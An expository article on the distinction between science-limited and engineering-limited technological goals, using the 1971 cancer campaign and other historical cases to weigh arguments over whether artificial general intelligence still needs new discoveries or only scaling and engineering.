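# Science-limited and engineering-limited technological goals, and which kind AGI is

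## The two kinds of goal and where the distinction comes from

An engineering-limited goal is a technological goal whose governing principles people already know when they begin work on it. Knowing the principles here means understanding cause and effect well enough to calculate roughly what a design will do before building it. Reaching the goal then takes only design, tools, materials, money and testing. A common example is the atomic bomb after physicists had discovered nuclear fission. A science-limited goal is one that nobody can reach until someone discovers a new principle or phenomenon. Cures for most cancers are a common example.

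Forecasters disagree about which kind of goal artificial general intelligence (AGI) is. AGI broadly means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Some forecasters think only engineering remains, some think AGI needs discoveries nobody has made, and some think it fits neither kind. The disagreement affects estimates of how long AGI will take and how much extra money can speed it up.

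### The 1971 argument over cancer

The distinction was at the centre of an American dispute about cancer research. On 9 December 1969 the *New York Times* ran a full-page advertisement telling President Richard Nixon that he could cure cancer. Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, traces it to the philanthropist Mary Lasker and her allies. In it, Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society who had pioneered drug treatment for childhood leukaemia, said that "we lack only the will and the kind of money and comprehensive planning" that had put a man on the moon.

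The Senate appointed a panel of consultants in 1970. The panel proposed a cancer agency independent of the National Institutes of Health, a national plan, and a budget that would grow from $230 million in fiscal 1971 to between $800 million and $1 billion by fiscal 1976. Congress named 1976, the bicentenary of American independence, as the target date for conquering cancer. In his State of the Union message of January 1971, Nixon called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". Four months later, in *Remarks About a Proposed National Cancer Program*, Nixon (1971) promised that the search would not fail for lack of money, but said its speed would also depend on "the genius of those who are working on the problem".

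Most biomedical scientists opposed the panel's plan. In a 1971 report on the fight, Time magazine printed a reply that people still repeat, from Sol Spiegelman, a researcher at Columbia University. He said that trying to cure cancer at that time was like trying to land on the moon without knowing "Newton's laws of motion". With those laws, an engineer can work out how much fuel a rocket needs and where it will be three days after launch. Without them, a larger budget would have produced more rockets but no way to aim them. The magazine added that scientists had understood fission "long before" they set out to build a bomb. That was an exaggeration, because physicists discovered fission in the winter of 1938–39 and the American bomb project was under way about three years later. But the discovery did come first, which is what matters for Spiegelman's comparison.

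Farber had argued since 1952 that laboratory research was far ahead of its application to patients. His side also had evidence, since drugs had already raised median survival in acute childhood leukaemia from four months to three years in many clinics. The two sides disagreed partly because the word "cancer" covers many diseases. Rettig counts nearly one hundred distinct varieties, and the obstacles differed among them. Doctors could find and treat early uterine cancer, and the main obstacle was getting women to take the Pap test regularly. For lung cancer, they had no good means of early diagnosis. A programme to "cure cancer" therefore combined science-limited and engineering-limited goals, and each side could point to real cases.

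The panel's chairman, the investment banker Benno Schmidt, did not think the science was complete. *Mission Possible?*, a retrospective by Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre on whose board he sat, quotes him recalling in 1995 that "we clearly needed fundamental basic research". The two camps disagreed about how far anyone could direct such research towards a chosen disease. That disagreement went back at least to 1945, when a medical committee advising Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science, concluded that "discovery cannot be achieved by directive". The committee contrasted antimalarial drugs, the product of a coordinated attack on one disease, with penicillin, which came out of fundamental research.

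Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and no general cure followed. When the Obama administration announced a cancer "moonshot" in 2016, the microbiologists Casadevall and Fang (2016) turned Spiegelman's remark into a rule in *Moonshot Science*. They proposed that a moonshot succeeds when researchers understand the underlying science well enough to concentrate on engineering a solution. They listed the bomb, the moon landing, HIV drugs and the human genome project as successes of this type. The rule's weakness is that after any success one can say that the science must have been sufficient. The rule is informative only if someone applies it at the start, using what people knew at the time. This is why a governing principle must allow calculation *before* building.

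### Earlier and later statements of the idea

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made much the same distinction nine years before Spiegelman, while studying why experts wrongly declare things impossible. In *Hazards of Prophecy*, Clarke (1962) sorted their mistakes into failures of nerve and failures of imagination.

In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they lead to an inescapable conclusion. Clarke's chief example is Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer, who argued at about the time of the Wright brothers' first flights that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry a man long distances through the air. Newcomb allowed that a wholly new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might change matters. He had mistaken an engineering-limited goal for a science-limited one. Clarke says that the basic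 facts of aeronautics were already in print. He slightly overstates this, since the Wrights had to make their own wind-tunnel measurements, but they needed no new physics.

A failure of imagination is more forgivable. The forecaster handles the available facts correctly, but the vital ones are still undiscovered and he does not admit that they might exist. Clarke's example is Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom and who made fun of people expecting to harness its energy. Rutherford died in 1937, and the first chain reaction ran in Chicago five years later. His reasoning was sound for the reactions he knew about, but he did not consider that another reaction might release more energy than it took to start, as uranium fission does.

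Clarke also offered a thought experiment that separates the products of the two kinds of goal. If Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin were shown a diesel engine or a helicopter, they would be astonished at the workmanship, but they would all see how it worked. They would not have the concepts to begin understanding a television set or a nuclear reactor. This difference has little to do with complexity. The early atomic bomb was, in outline, two lumps of metal brought together quickly, but a physicist of 1890 could have given excellent reasons why nothing would happen.

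Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing molecular nanotechnology, also used Leonardo as an example. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he argued that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because anyone who could state it would already have made it. But engineers can project what known laws permit long before anyone has the tools to build it. Leonardo could design workable gears because he understood how gears turn and push on one another, while his aircraft failed because he lacked the science of air flow. Drexler later called projecting from known laws "exploratory engineering" and took Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian theorist who worked out on paper what rockets could do, as his model.

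The economist Robin Hanson accepted most of Drexler's physics but objected to his timetable. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, written twenty-seven years after Drexler's first book, Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology, with no noticeable acceleration, which left one to three centuries to go. Known physical law can be used to work out what could eventually be built, but it is very little help in predicting how fast progress will be.

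Armstrong and Sotala (2012) were the first to apply the distinction systematically to AI forecasts, in *How We're Predicting AI*. They call the two kinds "grind", meaning "lots of hard work and money", and "insight", meaning "new unexpected ideas that will blow the field wide open". For insight, they cite the physicist David Deutsch, who held that AI requires a new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. They argue that people forecast grind reasonably well because they get feedback from similar projects. Release dates for video games, for example, are often too optimistic but seldom absurd, even though making the games takes a good deal of art and invention.

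It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom predicted when it would be settled, and Armstrong and Sotala argue that any such prediction would need much wider error bars than a prediction about grind. They add that AGI is harder still because the forecaster doesn't know what the missing insight is, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was at least clearly stated. Prediction would be easier if several different insights could each lead to AGI on its own, but the forecaster would need grounds for believing that.

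Armstrong and Sotala argued that a forecast that assumes grind should be accepted only if the forecaster has first shown that AI needs no new insight, and they found that forecasters often skipped this step. A typical forecaster who skipped it predicted that AI would arrive in the year computers matched some measured property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala singled out as an exception whole brain emulation, a proposal to scan a human brain in detail and simulate the scan on a computer. Its proponents had made a convincing case that the job was grind.

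### What it can mean to know the principles

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Armstrong and Sotala call it perhaps the ultimate example of grind, and they also use it as their example of a trend that people extrapolate without understanding its causes. Both descriptions are fair, and together they show that a claim to know "the principles" behind a goal is ambiguous. The speaker may mean an existence proof, a governing principle or an empirical regularity.

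An existence proof is something already in the world that shows a goal is physically possible. Birds were an existence proof for flight, and the human brain is one for general intelligence. An existence proof doesn't show how to build the thing, and Newcomb doubted human flight in his essay even though he knew that birds fly. A goal can also be engineering-limited without an existence proof. Physicists in 1940 knew of no natural uranium explosion but could still calculate what a chain reaction would do.

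One of Clarke's examples shows how much more a governing principle provides. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would need a million tons of take-off weight for every pound it carried to the moon and back. The true figure, with the fuels of the early 1960s, was very roughly one ton per pound. Campbell's arithmetic was correct, but he had assumed a wasteful flight path and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel overcoming gravity near the ground. Because both sides accepted the same physical laws, any competent reader could have found the mistake by redoing the calculation with better assumptions, without a test flight.

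An empirical regularity is a measured pattern that predicts results without explaining them. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call forecasts based on such patterns non-causal models, and note that some work very well. To test one, they suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have held. Moore's law passed easily, because it seemed to need little more than a surviving technological civilisation and perhaps a free market. But their earlier paper had left open what was driving the law and whether it would hold for each new chip technology. A causal theory often lets one calculate where a trend must end, which cannot be done from the trend line alone.

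Modern AI has regularities of this kind, and the best known are scaling laws. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data and computing power. Researchers can use one to estimate a model's error before training it, which resembles calculating before building. They have no comparably accepted theory of why the formula holds or which abilities a model with a given error will have. The dispute over AGI is largely about whether such regularities are enough to build it. AGI may already be an engineering problem if a reliable regularity can substitute for a governing principle. But if builders also need the explanation, or if the regularity describes the wrong quantity, researchers still have something to discover.

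### Why the kind of goal should affect time and money

When people know the principles, they can list most of the remaining work and divide it among teams. They can also pay for rival designs at the same time and discard the ones that fail in testing. Spending more can therefore shorten the work, up to a point. A project manager can also estimate roughly how much work remains, and the estimate should improve as the project goes on.

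A missing discovery cannot be scheduled in the same way. More money can pay for more scientists, but Rettig points out that returns diminish, since at some stage each new hire is less capable than the last. Money concentrated on one disease may also go to the wrong field, because medical discoveries, as the 1945 committee observed, had often come from "the most remote and unexpected fields of science". And years of work on a problem do not by themselves show that the answer is near.

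These are tendencies, and both have exceptions. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of automatic computing in the first half of the nineteenth century, but he could not finish his machine despite spending £17,000 of government money and much of his own fortune. According to Clarke, the precision engineering he needed for the cogs and gears did not exist. His goal was engineering-limited, yet it took about a hundred years to reach. Spending on a science-limited goal can also be well worth it. Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, credited the 1971 Act with paying for the tools of cell and molecular biology that later treatments depended on, and pointed out that Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop found the first cancer-causing genes in normal cells within ten years of it. The money sped up discovery, but it could not determine which discoveries came first or whether they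 would amount to a cure by 1976.

So the distinction is more useful for judging how predictable a goal is, and how much funding affects progress towards it, than for judging whether it is near.

### How a goal changes class

A goal's class can change over time. Releasing the energy of the atomic nucleus was science-limited throughout Rutherford's life and became engineering-limited with the discovery of fission, within two years of his death. Clarke thought the outcome was inevitable from then on, but added that without the war it "might well have taken the better part of a century". The pace of the remaining engineering work depended on how much people wanted the result.

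Treatment for AIDS went through the same change. Doctors described the first cases in 1981 without knowing the cause. Researchers identified the virus, HIV, in 1983, and the first antiretroviral therapy, AZT, became available in 1987. Chemists had made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment, so the compound already existed when doctors first described the disease. Casadevall and Fang attribute the speed of this progress to decades of earlier research on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs.

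People can also change their estimate of whether a goal is science-limited or engineering-limited when the goal itself has not changed. If engineers start out confident and then find that they lack a principle they need, the goal was science-limited all along and they had misjudged it. The possibility of this mistake matters for any goal whose principles people think they know because of a trend.

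### What counts as AGI

Like "a cure for cancer", the term AGI covers several goals. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term to Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who proposed it in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Its meaning has since drifted. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) separates two properties that current usage tends to combine, generality and level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If generality is the test, AGI arrived some years ago, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University said in 2023. In their view, which class AGI belongs to is already a question about the past.

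OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model likely marked the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *Welcome to the AGI era*). The charter's definition is stricter than the broad one because it requires machines to outperform people, but looser because it leaves out tasks nobody pays for and a minority of paid ones. A system could meet it despite serious gaps in its abilities, provided that the gaps were in tasks the definition leaves out.

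*A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives much more weight to gaps in ability. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human abilities. It then scores AI systems in these domains with tests adapted from human ones. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. The models did well on knowledge and very badly on storing long-term memories. Under this definition, a system that lacks even one faculty is not AGI. If building that faculty requires a new idea, AGI is science-limited, even if machines take over a great deal of paid work in the meantime.

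Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has an even more demanding standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. Adding data and computing power cannot meet this standard, because heavy use of both counts as a defect. Anyone who adopts it has largely committed to calling AGI science-limited before looking at any evidence about scaling.

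The broad definition, virtually any cognitive task at human level, does not build in an answer of this sort, but it is less precise. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, since people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has fixed a list of tasks or a way of adding up the results. The objection is sound if the definition is meant to give an exact threshold, but it has less force in clear cases. An AI that could not retain what it learned last week would fall short of the broad definition whichever human it was compared with, though it might still meet OpenAI's definition.

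## The case that AGI is now an engineering problem

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his blog, that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TIME reported the sentence alongside OpenAI's economic definition of AGI. The post as a whole is less bold, because Altman also wrote that there was "still so much we don't know" and that he expected more twists and turns, and he did not describe the method he had in mind.

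Other supporters of this view argue that researchers already have learning methods that work on almost any kind of task. Results improve predictably with more computing power and data, and faults that once looked fundamental have disappeared as builders scaled up the methods or made modest adjustments. On this account, the remaining work is to build larger data centres, create more training tasks and fix known weaknesses. The argument does not depend on knowing why the methods work, and several supporters admit that they can't explain it.

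### A short list of ingredients

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the most complete statement of this case. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still believed it (Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter very little and about seven things matter a lot. These include computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and a training objective that keeps working at any scale. The rest are techniques that keep the calculations numerically stable in a very large network.

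Amodei thinks two training objectives are good enough. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

Amodei's evidence that the approach is general comes first from OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction, and its skill did not carry over well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from text collected across the internet, and it began to do things nobody had trained it to do. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the data, though not very well. He expects reinforcement learning to develop in the same way. Laboratories began with mathematics contests, moved to programming and are now adding many other tasks.

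Scaling laws are the main evidence that pre-training improves predictably. Amodei said that in reinforcement learning, scores rise log-linearly with training, meaning each tenfold increase in training adds roughly the same number of points. Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like the ones for pre-training. Amodei replied that other companies had published such curves for mathematics contests, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. Outsiders can check the contest results but not Anthropic's broader claim.

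### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he wrote that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that expecting this required only believing in "straight lines on a graph".

He counted factors of ten in what he called effective compute, which is the physical computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A better algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power counts as one factor of ten. Because the two quantities multiply, their factors of ten add.

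| Factors of ten gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | Expected in the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 (best guess 5) |

Aschenbrenner then converted effective compute into ability. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of about the same size could produce something like an expert with a doctorate. This is the weakest part of the forecast, because computing power is measurable but the scale of ability is an analogy with children, which he himself called flawed. Anyone could use known physical laws to correct the astronomer Campbell's calculation about moon rockets, whereas a critic of Aschenbrenner can recount the factors of ten but has no law for calculating how much ability the next one will add. Two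 months later, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner thought new ideas were still necessary, but argued that individual discoveries look random while their combined effect is steady, making algorithms about three times as efficient each year. This is a serious answer to the claim that insights are unpredictable. An insurer can predict the number of fires in a year without knowing whose house will burn down. Similarly, a field that produces many small ideas may advance steadily even though nobody can predict any one of them. The argument works if the ideas can substitute for one another, but not if AGI depends on a particular idea that nothing else can replace.

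He named one area where that might be so, the supply of training data. Laboratories were running out of internet text, and research suggested that repeating text stopped helping after about sixteen passes. Without something new, he wrote, the existing approach would stop producing progress. His model for a solution was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which first imitated human games and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He called finding the equivalent for language models "a key research problem". He expected the laboratories to solve it but saw a real chance that progress would stall. So even this forecast, made largely from trend lines, depended partly on unfinished research. Amodei's account of reinforcement learning, if correct, describes much of the solution.

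### Faults that gave way

The MATH benchmark, a set of hard problems from high-school competitions, is Aschenbrenner's best example of an apparent limit that models soon passed. When it was released in 2021, the best models solved about 5 per cent of the problems. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced it, said that increasing budgets and model sizes would be impractical for achieving strong mathematical reasoning if scaling trends continued, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Google's Minerva reached 50 per cent by mid-2022, and the best score was over 90 per cent by 2024. Minerva was a large language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. It wrote out its working and chose the most common answer from many attempts.

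Aschenbrenner concluded that one should never bet against deep learning, the training of large neural networks. But the benchmark's creators had also extrapolated a trend, and they were wrong. The episode is good evidence that apparent limits can be overcome, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict when.

Aschenbrenner called the modest adjustments "unhobbling", because in his view they released abilities that a model already had. He estimated that asking a model to reason step by step helped more on mathematical problems than a tenfold increase in computing power. Another adjustment was to train a model on human ratings of its answers. Raters liked a small model trained this way as much as one more than a hundred times larger without that training. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured the combined effect of such adjustments on a set of tasks that models carry out on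 their own. The basic version of GPT-4 completed 5 per cent of the tasks. The version OpenAI released completed 20 per cent, and later training and better supporting software raised this to nearly 40 per cent.

In 2024 he listed several remaining faults. Models had no long-term memory, could not use a computer as a person does, and mostly answered without thinking first. The last two soon became much less severe. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning before answering. Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, had risen from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in a year and a quarter. But o1 may have been more than a modest adjustment. Altman called such models "the next paradigm", a phrase that people more often use for a discovery.

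On memory, Amodei pointed to the context window, the text that a model can consult while it works. A million tokens, or word fragments, hold as much as a person might read in days or weeks, and models learn from that text. He said that making the window longer "isn't a research problem". Companies need to train models on longer texts and find room in their chips to store the intermediate results for every token. Patel replied that windows had stayed at about the same length for two years, and that users reported worse performance as the windows filled up. Amodei suggested that performance drops when a company trains a model on short texts and then offers it for long ones. If so, more money and chips would fix the problem. He said existing methods "may just be enough" for the systems he has in mind, but that there might be gaps.

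### The dates laboratory leaders give

By January 2025, laboratory leaders had begun to give shorter estimates. *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes Amodei, who that month expected "powerful capabilities" in two to three years, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had moved from "as soon as 10 years" the previous autumn to "probably three to five years away".

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, and he sets a higher standard than most definitions do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. He thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He told Patel that he saw a 90 per cent chance of it existing within ten years, and that he had a hunch, at about fifty-fifty, that it would take only one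 to three years. Counted from early 2026, that is between early 2027 and early 2029.

Amodei divided the remaining 10 per cent about equally between two possibilities. One was an outside shock, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed chip factories. The other was that training on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, would not carry over fully to tasks without them, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He therefore put the chance of a scientific obstacle lasting ten years at only about one in twenty. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held "for only a year or two longer".

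Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more definite in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Asked about OpenAI's strategy, he said the company had settled the debate over how far text models could go: "it is going to go to AGI".

These executives know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also use such forecasts to raise money. A laboratory's spending is little guide to how confident its leaders are in the science, because it also depends on how soon they expect customers to pay. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying as much computing power as it could if he expected such valuable systems so soon. Amodei reasonably answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. If Anthropic committed to a trillion dollars of computing power a year and its revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

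### Versions that did not depend on language models

People made the engineering case before anyone had a useful language model. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a detailed version in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). The plan was to preserve a human brain, cut it into very thin slices and scan the slices in enough detail to show the connections between neurons. Software would turn the images into a wiring diagram with a model of each neuron, and a computer would run the result. If the copy was accurate enough, it would behave as the original brain had.

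The plan is attractive because it would not require anyone to understand intelligence. The roadmap proposed copying the brain, which is an existing example of a system that thinks. Researchers would need to know how the brain's small parts behave and how they are connected, and the copy should then think as the original does.

Sandberg and Bostrom could not say how much detail the copy needed. They estimated that simulating neurons as simple units that send pulses would take about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Modelling the electrical activity inside each cell would take about 10<sup>22</sup>, and including its chemistry would take more. How much detail is enough is a scientific question. Once someone had answered it, the project would be mostly engineering, but a wrong guess could change the computing power needed by a factor of ten thousand or more.

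In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the ideas available at the time. Transformative AI means AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She used biology to set a range for the answer, but did not propose to copy the brain.

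At the low end was the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. If the brain does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, then over roughly a billion seconds, or 32 years, it does about 10<sup>24</sup>. At the high end was a rough figure for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10<sup>41</sup>. Between them she placed several estimates for training a neural network of about the brain's size, and she gave each possibility a weight. She then projected how fast computing would become cheaper, how much more developers would spend, and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when

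budget × operations per dollar ≥ operations required.

Her median was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. In her calculation, computing power is the main constraint, and new ideas mainly have the effect of gradually reducing how much is needed. However, she left a 10 per cent chance that even her highest estimates of the amount needed would be too low.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the arrival of AGI depends on when we gain knowledge we now lack. He argued that brains and computers use their resources in different ways, so we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. The computation required depends on how well the builders understand intelligence. They might need very little if they understand it deeply, and something like as much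 as all of evolution used if they understand almost nothing. Forecasting the date from computing costs therefore also requires knowing when that understanding will come.

Yudkowsky cited as a precedent the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match that figure, and human-level AI to follow, by about 2010. Computers passed the figure, but human-level AI did not appear. Yudkowsky did not conclude that AGI was far away, because the missing knowledge might come soon and make existing computers more than sufficient.

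Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's work as a way to set bounds rather than pick a year. If enough computation can make up for ignorance, new knowledge can only bring the date forward. I find no fault in that logic, but the conclusion depends on the premise about computation.

 Training with the methods of 2020 would have to produce transformative AI at some affordable scale, which is the point that Yudkowsky disputed.

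### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Some people now say the engineering is finished. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said so at least twice in 2026. Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026) covered the first claim in March and noted that nobody could agree on what it meant. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited the new model. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he promised many more Nvidia chips in the same post.

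Huang's definition is narrow, which is a stronger objection than his obvious commercial interest. According to TechSpot, he said in March that an AI could run a company worth $1 billion, but not Nvidia. Running Nvidia is a cognitive task that at least one human can do, so an AI that cannot do it has not clearly met the broad definition of AGI.

OpenAI's statements also use more than one standard. In the week the company announced the likely onset of AGI, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives put progress towards AGI at 80 per cent and expected an internal AGI system by the end of the year. Such a percentage makes sense for a building project, where a manager can list the remaining work. Without such a list for AGI, it is hard to know what the 80 per cent measures.

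The claims still matter for the classification. If Astra meets OpenAI's definition, AGI in that sense needed no discoveries beyond those that went into Astra. That would not show that the same methods will reach a stricter standard.

### A regularity in place of a principle

Scaling laws let developers estimate a model's prediction error before training it, but not which abilities it will have. People who consider AGI an engineering problem must therefore assume that developers can build it by relying on an empirical regularity in place of a governing principle.

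For that to be true, the trend must continue beyond the range measured so far, and it must include the abilities that AGI requires. Amodei acknowledges that continuation is "not certain", though he gives weight to a decade of evidence. On abilities, he writes that more computing power and more training tasks bring predictable gains in "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". This claim doesn't cover skills we can't measure. Skills that are hard to measure are also hard to train for, and his remaining doubt is about those.

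He also admits that there is little theory. He describes training as closer to "growing" something than "building" it. He told Patel that it was a puzzle why models need trillions of words when people learn from far fewer, but guessed that the answer probably doesn't matter.

Developers may not need a theory of intelligence to build AGI. In the nineteenth century, plant breeders more than doubled the sugar content of beet by repeatedly choosing the sweetest plants, before biologists had an accepted theory of heredity. A dependable procedure and a trend were enough. But the breeders could not calculate how sweet a beet could become, or tell in advance whether selection would ever produce a trait that none of their plants carried. AI developers can likewise reach AGI without a theory if it lies further along the trends they already measure, but they will need a discovery if it depends on an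 ability that present training methods do not produce at any scale.

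## The case that AGI still needs new science

People who think AGI is science-limited make two arguments, which they often treat as one. The first is that nobody has a theory of intelligence, so nobody can calculate what to build. The second is that present methods lack particular abilities, which more computing power and data will not supply. Either argument could be right while the other is wrong. Engineers might reach AGI by trial and error without a theory, and a complete theory might show that present models only needed to be larger. Hardly anyone disputes that a theory is lacking, so the disagreement over the first argument is about whether that matters. People who make the second argument can predict what present methods will fail to do, and test results since 2025 have overturned some of those predictions.

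### No theory to calculate from

Armstrong and Sotala cited the Oxford physicist David Deutsch for the view that AI needs an insight. He gave his reasons in an essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. Deutsch has no doubt that AGI is possible, because a brain is a physical object, and the known laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object to any level of detail. But he held that the field had made no progress in six decades because it had misunderstood what it was trying to build.

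Deutsch thinks people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations. They do this by making guesses and then criticising them, which is how the philosopher Karl Popper described science. Nobody knows how to write a program that does this, and Deutsch thinks that without Popper's theory of knowledge we can't even begin to say what the program should do. He compared trying to build a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas to trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours. Such a machine sounds much like reinforcement learning, one of the two kinds of training that Amodei relies on. Deutsch later told a Cambridge audience that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, according to the summary of his talk in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and AI*.

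He still allowed that AGI could be near. Humans have the ability and chimpanzees lack it, so he reasoned that the information needed to produce it must lie in the few differences between their DNA. He therefore found it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough", though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. This inference is loose. The genetic difference may be small because an ape's brain already has most of what the ability requires, and a programmer would have to supply that part too.

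John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, later came to a similar position. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes Moravec's claim that when McCarthy set up Stanford's AI project in 1963, full machine intelligence within ten years seemed a plausible aim. But by the end of 1972, McCarthy thought it required at least one major stroke of genius. He estimated it would take between five and five hundred years, because researchers had not yet identified all the main problems.

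McCarthy's best-known remark is a joke about what AI needs. In the version that Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates to 1978, the field needs 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and only three-tenths of the money spent on the Manhattan Project. The numbers vary from one retelling to another. McCarthy also thought that the missing ideas might look obvious afterwards and still take a very long time to arrive. In a recorded talk, transcribed as *John McCarthy*, he pointed out that Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional logic, which Boole worked out 150 years later, and that Boole missed predicate logic. So even if Deutsch is right that only one idea is missing, that doesn't tell us when AGI will arrive.

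In *AGI and Superintelligence vs. Humans on Mars* (2020), William Benzon, an independent scholar who writes on language and the mind, compared arguments about AGI with arguments about sending people to Mars. Engineers understand the mechanical, chemical and electrical principles of a Mars mission, and they know a good deal about keeping a crew alive. So they can compare experience, such as a year on the space station or a robot landing, with the mission's requirements and see what is left to do. AI researchers could not do this even for a narrow goal such as machine translation, which in 2020 was useful but not good enough for legal documents. No method of evaluation produced a detailed list of what had to change. Benzon was sceptical about AGI, but he wrote that both sides were "just tap-dancing and hand-waving" and did not think his own arguments were strong.

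Martin and Halina add in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the bomb project had an unmistakable test of success. The first explosion showed that the design worked, whereas researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI.

These writers make a good case that nobody can calculate what AGI will require, but this doesn't show that AGI requires a discovery. A device can work before anyone has a theory of it, as the sugar-beet breeders' plants did. Without a theory, builders can't predict what an attempt will achieve, but they can still make the attempt. One of McCarthy's own comparisons suggests this. *John McCarthy* (Nilsson, 2012) quotes him as writing that we "understand human mental processes only slightly better than a fish understands swimming". But fish swim very well, and evolution produced them without understanding anything. Machine translation has also improved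 a great deal since 2020, though nobody first drew up the list that Benzon wanted.

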